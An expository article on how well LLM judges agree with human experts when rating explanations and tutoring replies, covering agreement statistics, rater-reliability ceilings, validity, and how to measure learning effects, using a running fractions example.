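# How reliably language models judge the quality of explanations given to people

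## Judges, experts and measures of agreement

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to rate, label or compare texts. Researchers began using LLM judges widely around 2023 as a cheap substitute for human raters, at first mostly to grade chatbot answers. They now also use them to judge explanations, such as a tutor's reply to a mistake, a lesson given over chat, or an answer to a patient's question. How much to trust these ratings depends on whether they are meant to measure what the explainer did, whether it suited the person, or whether the person ended up better informed. It also depends on how the ratings are checked. Researchers usually compare them with human experts' ratings of the same texts and report the agreement using one of half a dozen statistics, which are easy to misread.

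Suppose a student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 by adding the numerators and the denominators, and three tutors reply. Tutor A derives the right answer by converting one half to 3/6 and one third to 2/6, then adding them to get 5/6. Tutor B asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. It is less, and adding a third to a half cannot make it smaller, so a student who follows the question through finds the mistake alone. Tutor C praises the student and says "try again". Few teachers would defend C's reply, but they could reasonably disagree about A's and B's, since A's contains everything the student needs to know but leaves the student nothing to do, while B's helps only if the student can take the next step.

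### Running a judge

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe a judge as a function that takes the text to evaluate, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score, label or ranking, possibly with reasons and suggestions. In practice, a prompt specifies all of this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt that describes the model as an expert evaluator and requires step-by-step reasoning followed by a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In the fractions example, the prompt would contain the student's line, one reply, perhaps the correct sum, and a rubric (a written description of what earns each score).

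Some judges are reward models, which, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) explains, are trained to output a number for a text. A reward model usually gives no reasons, and its criteria come from its training data. A prompted judge can apply different criteria to different tasks, but its verdicts may change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the replies.

A judge can score one reply at a time, choose between two, or rank a longer list. Choosing between two often gives more information than scoring each separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 distinct values, so 60% of 7,000 pairs tied. Landesberg then gave it the same pairs side by side. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference labels ranked one answer higher, GPT-5 now nearly always picked one, and picked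 correctly 78.5% of the time. In an example from teaching, in *EducationQ* (2025), a judge chose between two dialogues in each of 50 pairs and matched the majority of a panel of educators on 39, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

When choosing between two texts side by side, some judges favour whichever is in a particular position, first or second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs shown in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, favoured one position about 69% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a point of the even split expected from an unbiased judge. Qwen was also among the most consistent judges in the study, scoring above 0.95 on a correlation-like measure when it saw the same pairs again. A judge's repeated ratings can therefore agree with each other (reliability) without tracking what they are supposed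 to track (validity).

*Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) describes a careful set-up. The researchers had 2,140 messages from an AI tutor, too many to label by hand, so they used GPT-5.6 Terra as a judge. They gave it everything the human annotators had: the codebook (the document that defines each label), the conversation, the task with its solution, and the tutor's views of the student's paper. They adjusted the prompts on 39 messages, froze the prompts, and then measured agreement on 155 other messages, because using the same messages for both steps would have inflated the measured agreement. They also chose a different model from the one doing the tutoring, so that no model judged its own messages.

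### Experts and explanatory dialogues

Expert annotators are people with teaching or subject expertise whose labels serve as the standard. Some of their agreement legitimately comes from resolving disagreements during labelling. In the project behind *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts labelled transcripts of real tutoring sessions, resolving their disagreements and refining the codebook as they went. They finished with 29 kinds of tutoring move and a set of consensus labels. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller scheme for a competition in rating tutors' replies to mathematical mistakes. Annotators answered "yes", "to some extent" or "no" to whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, offered guidance and made clear what to do next. One reply consisted only of "That was a very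 good try!" It earned a "no" on the last question, and every competing system predicted that label.

Chehbouni and colleagues object that human ratings are often a poor standard. They examined how later studies of model judges used one popular collection of rated summaries, and found that researchers had given the models differing definitions of "fluency", or none, and had replaced the original five-point scale with scales of three or a hundred points. Agreement between the judge and humans is then hard to interpret, because the two may have answered different questions. The objection applies more to vague criteria such as "helpful" than to "identifies the mistake", where the codebook leaves less room for interpretation.

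Many of these texts are explanatory dialogues, in which an explainer tries to help a recipient understand something. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts the philosopher Douglas Walton's idea that such a dialogue transfers knowledge from one party to the other. Walton added an examination stage, in which the explainer tests whether the recipient has understood or only claims to. In *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*, Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022) defined ten explanation moves, including testing prior knowledge and testing understanding, so that annotators could label dialogues turn by turn. *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (2024) applied these moves to 399 everyday dialogues and defined a dialogue's quality by whether the recipient came to understand. For the ReWIRED corpus, Anagnostopoulou, Feldhus and colleagues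 (2025) had education experts mark teaching acts within single turns.

Explanations also matter to people who want to keep AI systems under control. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In several proposals, an AI system explains or argues for an answer and a person decides whether to accept it, which works only if the explanation has informed the person. The paper describes experiments in which non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do, and experts then check the outcome. Experts are scarce outside experiments, and none could check a system that surpasses them all. A model that could judge whether an explanation had informed its recipient might do some of this checking.

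### Counting matches

Percentage agreement is the share of replies to which the judge and the experts give the same label. Suppose experts label 100 tutor replies like A, B and C, calling 85 good and 15 bad. A constant judge, which calls every reply good regardless of content, agrees with the experts on 85% of them.

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

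$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies to which both raters give the same label, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by luck alone. For the constant judge, $p_e$ is 1 × 0.85 + 0 × 0.15 = 0.85, the same as $p_o$, so kappa is 0.

A sorting judge reads the replies and, like the experts, calls 85 of them good. It matches the experts on 78 good replies and 8 bad ones, wrongly rejects 7 and wrongly accepts 7. Agreement is 86%, only one point above the constant judge, even though the sorting judge's ratings carry a fair amount of information and the constant judge's carry none. Chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, so the sorting judge's kappa is (0.86 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.45.

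Macro F1 also shows the constant judge's weakness. For a single label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the label "bad", precision is the share of replies the judge labels bad that the experts also label bad, and recall is the share of replies the experts label bad that the judge also labels bad. Macro F1 averages the F1 values of all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The sorting judge and the constant judge both have an F1 of 0.92 on good replies, but on bad replies the sorting judge has 0.53 and the constant judge has 0.

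AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits judges that give scores. It is the probability that a randomly drawn good reply scores higher than a randomly drawn bad one, with ties counting half. Guessing yields 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a judge that scores everything too generously can still reach 1, but its user must then find the right cut-off between good and bad replies.

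| | Constant judge | Sorting judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies called good | 100 | 85 |
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 86% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.45 |
| Macro F1 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The constant judge gets almost the same scores on real data. On the question of whether a reply identifies the mistake, Kochmar and colleagues also counted "to some extent" as "yes". On their development set, a program that always answers "yes" is then right 85% of the time and has a macro F1 of 0.46.

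Kappa can mislead in the other direction when one label is very rare. If experts call only 2 replies in 100 bad, and the judge also calls 2 bad but picks the wrong ones, agreement is 96% and kappa is −0.02. With evenly split labels, 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against humans on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds that hardly ever occurred. A kappa near zero on a rare label may rest on a handful of cases, so it helps to know how many there were.

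A paper's percentage agreement and kappa also need careful comparison, because they may cover different items. On MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences, Norman and colleagues report 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they attribute such gaps to chance agreement. But chance agreement would have to be about 69% to explain the whole gap, and three roughly equally common labels (first better, second better, tie) would produce only about 33%. The more likely reason for much of the gap is that the percentage excludes pairs that experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them.

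For more than two raters, Fleiss' kappa averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each item and applies the same correction, with chance agreement computed from the pooled labels. If two of three experts call reply A good and the third calls it bad, one of the three pairs agrees. Kochmar and the five other organisers reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 on a trial set of 83 replies before they discussed their differences. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also handles graded scales. On the handwritten-mathematics messages, GPT-5.6 Terra's alpha with each annotator was 0.87 to 0.93 for the purpose of a message and 0.66 to 0.69 for the tutoring moves in it.

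Correlation is the usual measure of agreement for scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the judge's scores and the experts' scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how similarly the two order the items. Both run from −1 to 1 and ignore a constant offset, so a judge that gives every reply exactly one point less than the experts do correlates perfectly with them without ever giving the same score. Something similar happened in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), where 16 managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated ten business recommendations on four five-point scales. The model's Spearman correlation with the managers' average was 0.715, but its mean score was 3.53 against their 4.58, and it came within one point of their average only 57.5% of the time.

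For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning under German law, supplements the judge's correlations with the average size of its errors and with kappa for the pass-or-fail decision. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) treats correlation with human scores as only a first step. It then averages the judge's kappa with each of three annotators and compares the result with the 0.80 that humans reach with one another.

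### When experts disagree

If teachers disagree about A and B, no judge can match them all. How much this costs follows from a simple model of rating, which Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, applies to essays. Write an expert's rating as X = T + e, where T is the reply's true score (the average that a very large pool of experts would give) and e is this expert's error, unrelated to T and to other experts' errors. The reliability of the rating is the share of its variance that comes from T. A perfect judge outputs T itself. The covariance of T with X is just the variance of T, because the error contributes nothing, and dividing by both standard deviations gives

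$$\mathrm{corr}(T, X) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_X} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If an expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.49, even a perfect judge correlates with them at only 0.70. Such low reliability is not unusual. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), individual people rated model-written interpretations of qualitative research material with reliabilities between 0.49 and 0.55. Averaging ratings raises reliability because independent errors partly cancel. The mean of three ratings, each with a reliability of 0.49, has a reliability of about 0.74, and a perfect judge would correlate with that mean at 0.86.

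Under the same model, two experts with a reliability of 0.49 should correlate at 0.49, the square of the ceiling. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, tested this relation by splitting the raters in existing datasets into halves. For one set of speech-quality ratings, the squared ceiling was 0.798 and the halves correlated at 0.801. For a much noisier set, the figures were 0.258 and 0.297. Cumlin also compared an automatic speech rater with the ceiling on recordings with bursts of distortion. The ceiling was 0.70, and the automatic rater's correlation with the human ratings was 0.39. Noise in the human ratings accounts for the gap between 0.70 and 1, and the automatic rater's own errors account for the gap between 0.39 and 0.70.

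A consensus of experts contains less error than any one expert's ratings, so a judge can agree with the consensus more than the experts agree with each other without being especially good. Uto calculates this effect for essays by learners of English, each scored by two raters. The raters' agreement with each other was 0.50 on a kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A scorer as error-prone as one rater would reach 0.58 against the raters' average, and a perfect scorer would reach 0.82. Papers that treat agreement between humans as the upper limit therefore set it much too low. The gap between human performance and the true limit can be even wider. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a single trained rater of spoken fluency had a reliability of 0.37 and correlated at 0.62 with the consensus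 of 80 raters, against a ceiling of 0.99. A machine that correlated at 0.70 with that consensus would beat the single rater but remain far below the ceiling.

Comparing a model's agreement with a consensus to the agreement between individual people can exaggerate how well the model judges relative to them. In the study of managers, pairs of managers correlated at only 0.158 on average, and the paper compares this with the model's correlation of 0.715 with their consensus. A fairer comparison is one manager's correlation with the consensus, which is roughly 0.34 under Uto's formula. The model's correlation is still higher, but it is based on only ten recommendations. *DeepSurvey* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring agreement with individual experts in both cases. Its judge of machine-written literature surveys had a mean kappa of 0.65 with individual experts, compared with 0.70 between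 the experts themselves.

A judge's measured agreement with experts can depend as much on how a match is defined as on the judge itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority 51% of the time. When experts split over a reply, either verdict matches at least one of them, so disagreement on the panel raises the first figure. *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends separating the items on which humans agree from those on which they do not, since one overall correlation can hide how the judge performs on each group.

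All these ceilings assume that experts err independently. Uto grants that they may instead share a bias, which averaging would not remove, and that the true ceiling would then be lower than the calculated one. If a whole panel favors complete worked solutions, it will overrate reply A however many members it has, and a judge with the same bias will look better than one without it. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a test of two locally run judges, nine annotators correlated with each other at 0.97 on average. When human ratings are that consistent, disagreement among the raters can hardly explain why a judge's ratings differ greatly from theirs.

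### Averages and single replies

The sorting judge missed 7 of the 15 bad replies and rejected 7 good ones. Its total of 85 good replies still matched the experts' total, so comparing only the totals would make it look perfect. Errors on single replies cancel in a total, and their effect on an average shrinks as the number of replies grows.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and judge ratings of the conduct of 25 language models. Across 300 single samples, the ratings correlated between 0.14 (for how deferential a response was) and 0.60 (for how guarded it was). Averaging the ratings for each model raised agreement substantially. Judges like these can help to rank models or tutoring programs, but the lower single-sample correlations apply when someone needs to know whether a particular student got a good reply.

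A high correlation across single items may not show that a judge can tell better answers from worse ones to the same question, since some of the correlation can come from differences between questions. Landesberg took 5,000 questions with four candidate answers each. Across all answers, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, but most of the variation in both sets of scores lay between questions, as some questions drew only good answers and others drew none. Among answers to the same question, the correlation fell to 0.27. When GPT-5 had to pick the best of the four, it succeeded 32% of the time, against 25% for a random pick, and achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect picking would have brought. Similarly, a judge of tutoring could correlate fairly well with experts because it has learned that replies about fractions tend to be worse than replies about whole numbers,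 yet be close to guessing when it chooses between two replies to the same question.

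## What a rating of an explanation can measure

A model's agreement with experts means little unless we know what the experts rated. They may have rated teaching moves, which are the explainer's visible actions in the transcript, such as naming a mistake or checking understanding. They may have rated fit, which is how well the explanation suits this recipient's knowledge and needs at this moment. Or they may have estimated the learning effect, which is how much better recipients do on a later test with the explanation than without it. The same explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another.

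The three replies to the student who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 are A's full solution, B's question about 2/5 and 1/2, and C's "try again". An annotator needs only the text to label the teaching moves. A ranks first on a rubric that rewards complete, correct content, and B ranks first on one that rewards making the student think. C ranks last on both.

Fit also depends on the student. Suppose Mia knows that 2/5 is less than 1/2 but has never used such a comparison to check a sum. B's question suits her. Omar cannot compare the two fractions, so B's question would give him a second problem, and A suits him better. Lena has added fractions correctly all week and slipped because she was in a hurry. C's "Try again" is all she needs, so it fits her best even though it is the worst reply on either rubric. A's full solution would waste her time.

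Measuring the learning effect requires testing students. Suppose 40% of students who get no reply from a tutor can solve a new sum such as 1/4 + 2/3 a week later. Reply A raises this to 60% for everyone, while reply B raises it to 80% among students who can compare fractions and has no effect on the rest. A adds 20 points to the class average. B adds 40 points times the share of students who can compare fractions, so it raises the average more than A does if over half the class can. The better reply could therefore differ between two classes, and no one could tell why from the replies alone.

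### Fit, seen from outside and from inside

Researchers can measure fit by asking outsiders or recipients. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) did both in *ELI-WHY*. They had GPT-4 write about 30,000 "why" questions, starting from 50 examples such as "Why do lions roar?", and kept 13,392 after removing duplicates and questions too specialised for lay readers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 then wrote explanations for adults with an elementary, high-school or graduate education.

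In the first study, people recruited online acted as educators. They saw a question with one GPT-4 explanation, without knowing its intended reader, and chose the level it suited. The study covered 400 questions, with three raters per explanation. The majority picked the intended level about 50% of the time. Guessing among three equally common levels would succeed 33% of the time, so kappa is about 0.25. Raters placed most explanations at high-school level, whatever their intended level. They rated an elementary explanation of blood types as high-school level, partly because it mentioned molecules and antigens. A standard readability formula also placed GPT-4's elementary explanations at 10th to 12th grade on average.

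For comparison, the raters judged web explanations for 40 of the questions, and 79% of these matched their intended level, a kappa of about 0.69. The paper describes these explanations as the work of lay people, but its own authors collected them, taking elementary ones from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", high-school ones from blogs and popular web pages, and graduate ones from research papers. A forum post and a journal article are easy to tell apart by style, so part of the gap between 79% and 50% may come from easier guessing. The "educators" needed a high-school education to take part but no teaching experience, so they were not expert annotators either.

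The second study collected judgments from the recipients of the explanations, who were adults with an elementary or high-school education and graduates in physics or psychology. Five people from each background responded to each of 40 questions, giving 200 responses per background. Participants read a randomly chosen explanation and reported whether it introduced a concept that was new to them. If it did not, they got the next harder explanation. If it did, they reported whether the new concept connected to something they already knew, and they got the next easier explanation if there was no connection. An explanation counted as informative when a participant reported both a new concept and a connection to something they already knew.

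On average, the web explanations were 20% more informative than GPT-4's in relative terms. (The paper also describes GPT-4's explanations as 20% less informative, but the equivalent figure is 17%.) The gap was largest for graduates. For physics graduates, only 19% of the questions had a GPT-4 explanation that was both informative and written for their level. The selection of explanations favored GPT-4, because the study used only those that the first group of raters had placed at the intended level.

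Neither study tested the learners' knowledge, and the researchers told them so in the instructions. The learners' answers measure fit, meaning whether an explanation felt new and connected to what they already knew. Even as a measure of fit, the answers miss some explanations that helped. One participant reported that an explanation of day and night had refined their understanding, but it counted as uninformative because they already knew that the Earth rotates.

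GPT-4 is also long out of date. *Classroom AI* (2026) tested models built to write for particular school grades, and 108 participants sorted the models' answers by grade. Their order agreed with the intended one at a Kendall's tau of 0.76, so about 88% of pairs were in the right order. This result is not directly comparable with the 50% for GPT-4, because sorting several answers is easier than naming the level of one answer on its own.

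### The learning effect as a difference

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machine learning. An "ultra-strong" system would not only learn something but also teach it to people, so that they performed better than if they had studied the same data alone. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, express the standard as a formula. Let H be a population of learners and E a set of examples of the skill to learn, such as adding fractions. Researchers draw two separate random groups from H. Group H₁ studies the examples, and group H₂ studies M(E), the explanation that machine M produced from them. Both groups then solve new problems without the material in front of them. The effect of the explanation is the difference between their mean scores:

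$$\text{effect} = \bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1$$

Here x̄₂ is the mean score of group H₂, which had the explanation, and x̄₁ is the mean score of group H₁, which did not. Because the problems are new, remembering that the answer was 5/6 does not help. The control group also has something to study, so the explanation has to help people more than what they can work out for themselves. If the control group has a good worked example, a reply may show no benefit even though it would have shown one against a group with nothing to study.

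The formula applies to groups, which makes it difficult to rate single dialogues. A student cannot both receive reply A and not receive it, so nobody can observe the learning effect of one reply on one student. A judge that reads a single transcript can at best predict the average effect on similar students.

The difference can be negative. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues call an explanation beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative (*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, 2020). They taught people winning strategies for noughts and crosses and for a disguised version of it. Some explanations left people significantly worse at choosing moves than studying alone did, although the strategies were correct. They propose that an explanation does harm when it is too complex for the learner to absorb, and brings no benefit when applying it takes as much mental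 effort as solving the problem without it. Raters may not notice either problem. In the 2025 trial, explanations that LLM judges had rated highly gave people no advantage over studying alone.

### The value of an explanation for a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) evaluates explanations using a decision rather than a test. Someone has to act without knowing the true state of the world, and the payoff depends on both the action and the state. The value of an explanation is the amount it adds to the expected payoff. In one example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, while doing nothing always has a payoff of 0.5.

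The framework compares real decision-makers with an ideal agent who knows all the relevant probabilities and always picks the best action. If this agent sees information X, such as a scan, its expected payoff is

$$R_X = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s) \mid X = x\right]\right]$$

where a is the action, s the true state and u the payoff. In words, the agent takes the best action for each scan, and R_X is the average over all scans.

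Some invented numbers show how the three quantities in the framework differ. Half of all scans look suspicious, and 70% of the patients with suspicious scans are ill, compared with 10% of the others. Overall 40% are ill, so an agent who sees no scans does best by never doing a biopsy, which scores 0.50. An ideal agent who sees the scans does biopsies only on suspicious cases and averages 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60. Real doctors who do biopsies on 80% of the suspicious cases and 20% of the others average 0.54. Suppose a random half of the doctors also get an explanation of an AI system's reading of the scan. The doctors in that half do biopsies on 90% of the suspicious cases and 10% of the others, and average 0.57.

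| Quantity | Definition | Biopsy example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value: the most that good use of the scans could add | Ideal agent with scans, minus ideal agent without | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary value: the part that doctors do not yet capture | Ideal agent with scans, minus ideal agent who sees only the doctors' unaided decisions | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural value: the causal effect of the explanation | Doctors with the explanation, minus doctors without | 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03 |

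The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation. It shows whether the decision leaves room for improvement, and if it is close to zero, no explanation can help much. Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the scan and the AI's prediction has no value to an ideal agent who already has both, because it adds no information. Such explanations are useful only because people are not ideal agents. An expert or language model that can already add fractions is in a similar position to the ideal agent when rating reply A. The reply gives the rater no new information, so the rater has to predict how it would affect someone who can't add fractions.

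Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI prediction. Highlighting the words that had influenced the prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 10. Random highlighting does not explain the AI's prediction, so a rater who knew the words were random would presumably give it the lowest score.

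In a second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Someone using the framework would have predicted this, because most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's unaided decisions already reflected.

People in these experiments could see the explanation while they decided. A student who can look at reply A will get 1/2 + 1/3 right every time, so A has a large behavioural value for that sum, but this value doesn't measure whether the student can do the next one. Ai and colleagues measure the learning effect by taking the explanation away before the test. Their measure is the relevant one for a student who will sit an exam alone, while Guo and colleagues' measure suits a doctor who will see an explanation with every scan.

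### Reliable judges and valid ones

Measurement theory in the social sciences distinguishes random error, which makes an instrument unreliable because repeated measurements differ, from systematic error, which makes it invalid because its scores no longer reflect the concept it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have studied the reliability of LLM judges extensively but have looked at only two of the seven kinds of validity they list. These are convergent validity, here meaning that the judge's scores correlate with human ratings, and face validity, meaning only that the results look plausible. Language models do well on face validity almost automatically, since they write fluent reasons for wrong verdicts as well as right ones. According to the paper, studies of these reasons checked whether they were coherent or stable, but not whether they reflected how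 the judge had reached its verdict.

Predictive validity is especially important for explanations. If ratings are meant to show how much people learn, higher-rated explanations should lead to better test results. Discriminant validity also matters. A clarity score should not rise just because an explanation is more relevant or detailed. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance.

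Correlation with human ratings is weak evidence of validity if people and models respond to the same irrelevant feature. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), the length of an explanation correlated with its ratings from both people (0.46) and models (0.51). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that simple predictors given only the surface form of two answers could reproduce 67% of the human votes on MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing the content.

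Agreement among several LLM judges is even weaker evidence. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three human annotators rated legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The LLM judges agreed with each other far more than the humans did, but their shared pattern of ratings did not match how the humans rated individual cases.

Chen and colleagues also tested validity directly. They made small edits to scientific claims and asked seven judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the form, so a valid judge should keep its verdict. Others made the claim stronger or broader, for instance by deleting "may" or changing "this basin" to "all basins", so the verdict should change. Three human annotators decided which edits really altered the claim. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless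 edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the others. A judge that always gives the same verdict would score 100% on the harmless edits and 0% on the others. The seven judges changed their verdict after 45% of the edits that extended a claim to a new domain and 21% of those that removed a hedge. These results suggest that many judges would miss a similar change in an explanation, such as "usually" becoming "always".

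Whether agreement with experts shows that a judge is accurate depends on what is being rated. A teaching move, such as naming the mistake, is visible in the text, so if careful experts agree that a reply makes it, they are almost certainly right, and a judge that agrees with them is measuring the right thing. When experts rate how much an explanation will help someone learn, they are only predicting, so a judge that matches their ratings may be repeating their errors.

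### Two hard cases

Suppose a fourth tutor, D, defends the student's answer with two bags of marbles. One bag holds two marbles and the other holds three, and each has one red marble. When the bags are combined, two of the five marbles are red, so D concludes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The explanation is clear and concrete, and the marble count is correct, but the conclusion about addition is false because the fractions refer to bags of different sizes.

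D gives an example, connects it to something familiar and responds to the student's own reasoning. A rater using a rubric of teaching moves will catch the error only if the rubric has a line for correctness and the rater knows the subject. D may do best of all when recipients rate its fit, since a student could easily answer yes to both questions Joshi and colleagues asked. D's effect on learning is probably negative, because some students who would have found their mistake now have a reason to keep it.

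The decision framework separates D's effect on people from the information in D's reply. An explanation never has negative value to the ideal agent, who knows how often each explainer is wrong and can ignore or reverse what they claim. If a question had two possible answers and D always defended the wrong one, D would be as useful to this agent as a tutor who was always right. Students do not know D's record, so the behavioural value for them can be well below zero.

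Tests can also fail to reveal that an explanation is false. A child who learns that "you cannot take 5 from 3" will get every subtraction right for the first few years of school, until the class reaches negative numbers. A test given before then would show a positive learning effect for a false explanation. Anyone who uses the learning effect as a standard therefore has to choose test problems on which the false rule and the true one give different answers.

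A fifth tutor, E, mumbles that "the bottoms, they have to be the same, so, sixths, and then you just do the tops". E gives no reason, never names the mistake and asks no questions, so most rubrics would rank E well below A and B. But if the student then solves 1/4 + 2/3, which they could not have done before, E's reply helped them learn, and the low rating does not reflect that.

How good the explanation was depends on the test. The new sum has the same form as the old one, so the student may have learned a procedure without understanding why 2/5 was too small. Ai and colleagues used a wider test in their 2025 trial. After teaching people how to look for a fault in an electric circuit, they also had them use the same strategy to look for a clog in a system of water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

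E's words may also have had nothing to do with the improvement. Random highlighting helped people spot fake reviews, perhaps because it made them read more closely. Similarly, any reply might make a student look at the sum again. Reply C is a good control because "try again" sends the student back to the sum without explaining anything. If students do as well after C as after E, the improvement came from the second look rather than the explanation.

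## Recognising what happened in a teaching dialogue

Agreement between LLM judges and human annotators on labels for teaching moves has ranged from below zero to almost perfect, though this labelling ought to be easier than rating fit or predicting learning because all the evidence is in the transcript. Some of the variation in agreement comes from better models, but much of it comes from how researchers worded the question, which dialogues they tested, and how they arrived at the human labels.

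### Labelling teaching acts

In a video series by the magazine *WIRED*, an expert explains one topic to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a colleague. For *Human and LLM-based Assessment of Teaching Acts in Expert-led Explanatory Dialogues*, Anagnostopoulou, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) turned 26 of these videos into ReWIRED, a corpus of 130 dialogues. Drawing on theories of instruction, they defined nine teaching acts, such as assessing prior knowledge, stating knowledge, comparing the concept with a related one, and testing understanding. Annotators marked the exact words that performed each act. More than half of the turns contained several acts.

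Four annotators with education degrees and classroom experience labelled the corpus, two on each half. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.44. Many passages allow more than one label. In one turn, one annotator saw a statement of knowledge and the other saw a comparison and a generalisation. The same could happen with a tutor who says that adding halves to thirds is like adding dollars to euros, because you have to convert first. This compares fractions with money but also states a rule. To get a single set of labels, the researchers merged the two annotators' labels for each half with an older set made by non-experts.

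They then tested GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5 with few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains worked examples but the model gets no extra training. The output format made a large difference. GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 42% when it listed the passages in JSON, a structured data format, and 72% when it put brackets around them in the text. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 76% with brackets, the best few-shot result, but only 48% when it wrote its labels as program code. The worked examples were the three preceding turns with their correct labels, so even the 76% relied on labels that nobody would have for a new dialogue.

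All seven combinations of model and format were best at recognising statements of knowledge. Four were worst at recognising tests of understanding, which matters because explainers use these tests to find out whether an explanation has worked.

Models scored much higher after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples). BERT, a small language model from 2018, reached 84%, and GPT-4o-mini reached 99%. The 99% measures agreement with the merged labels on parts of the corpus that the model had not trained on. It shows that a small model can learn to apply this labelling scheme to this kind of dialogue almost perfectly, but not that the labels are right or that the model recognises teaching acts better than the teachers do. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues point out that the model learned from many examples of settled labels, while the teachers worked from written definitions and a few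 examples.

The score is also surprisingly high for labels on which experts disagreed so much. If their disagreements were random, the merged labels should still contain some randomness, which no model can predict. Perhaps the merging followed a regular pattern that the model learned. Or perhaps the model used clues that it would not have on a new corpus, for instance if turns from one dialogue ended up in both the training and the test data. A test on dialogues from outside the video series would help to settle this, but the researchers did not run one.

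### From acts to quality

An explainer can perform every teaching act and still explain badly. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues therefore also collected ratings on 13 criteria, which they call IXQUISITE. Six concern the function of the explainer's actions, such as checking understanding or connecting an analogy to the concept, and seven concern form, such as coherence and difficult vocabulary. The four teachers rated how far each criterion was present in each dialogue on a three-point scale. GPT-4o was given the whole dialogue and gave scores from 0 to 10 on questions such as how well the explainer checks the student's understanding.

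The paper concludes that GPT-4o's ratings match the teachers' remarkably well, but it compares only the averages for the five levels of knowledge and reports no correlation across individual dialogues. In those averages, for example, both the teachers and GPT-4o gave higher ratings for checking prior knowledge when the listener knew less. GPT-4o could easily tell from the transcript whether the listener was a child. A judge that gave 8 to every conversation with a child and 3 to every conversation with a colleague would reproduce the trend without distinguishing a good conversation with a child from a bad one.

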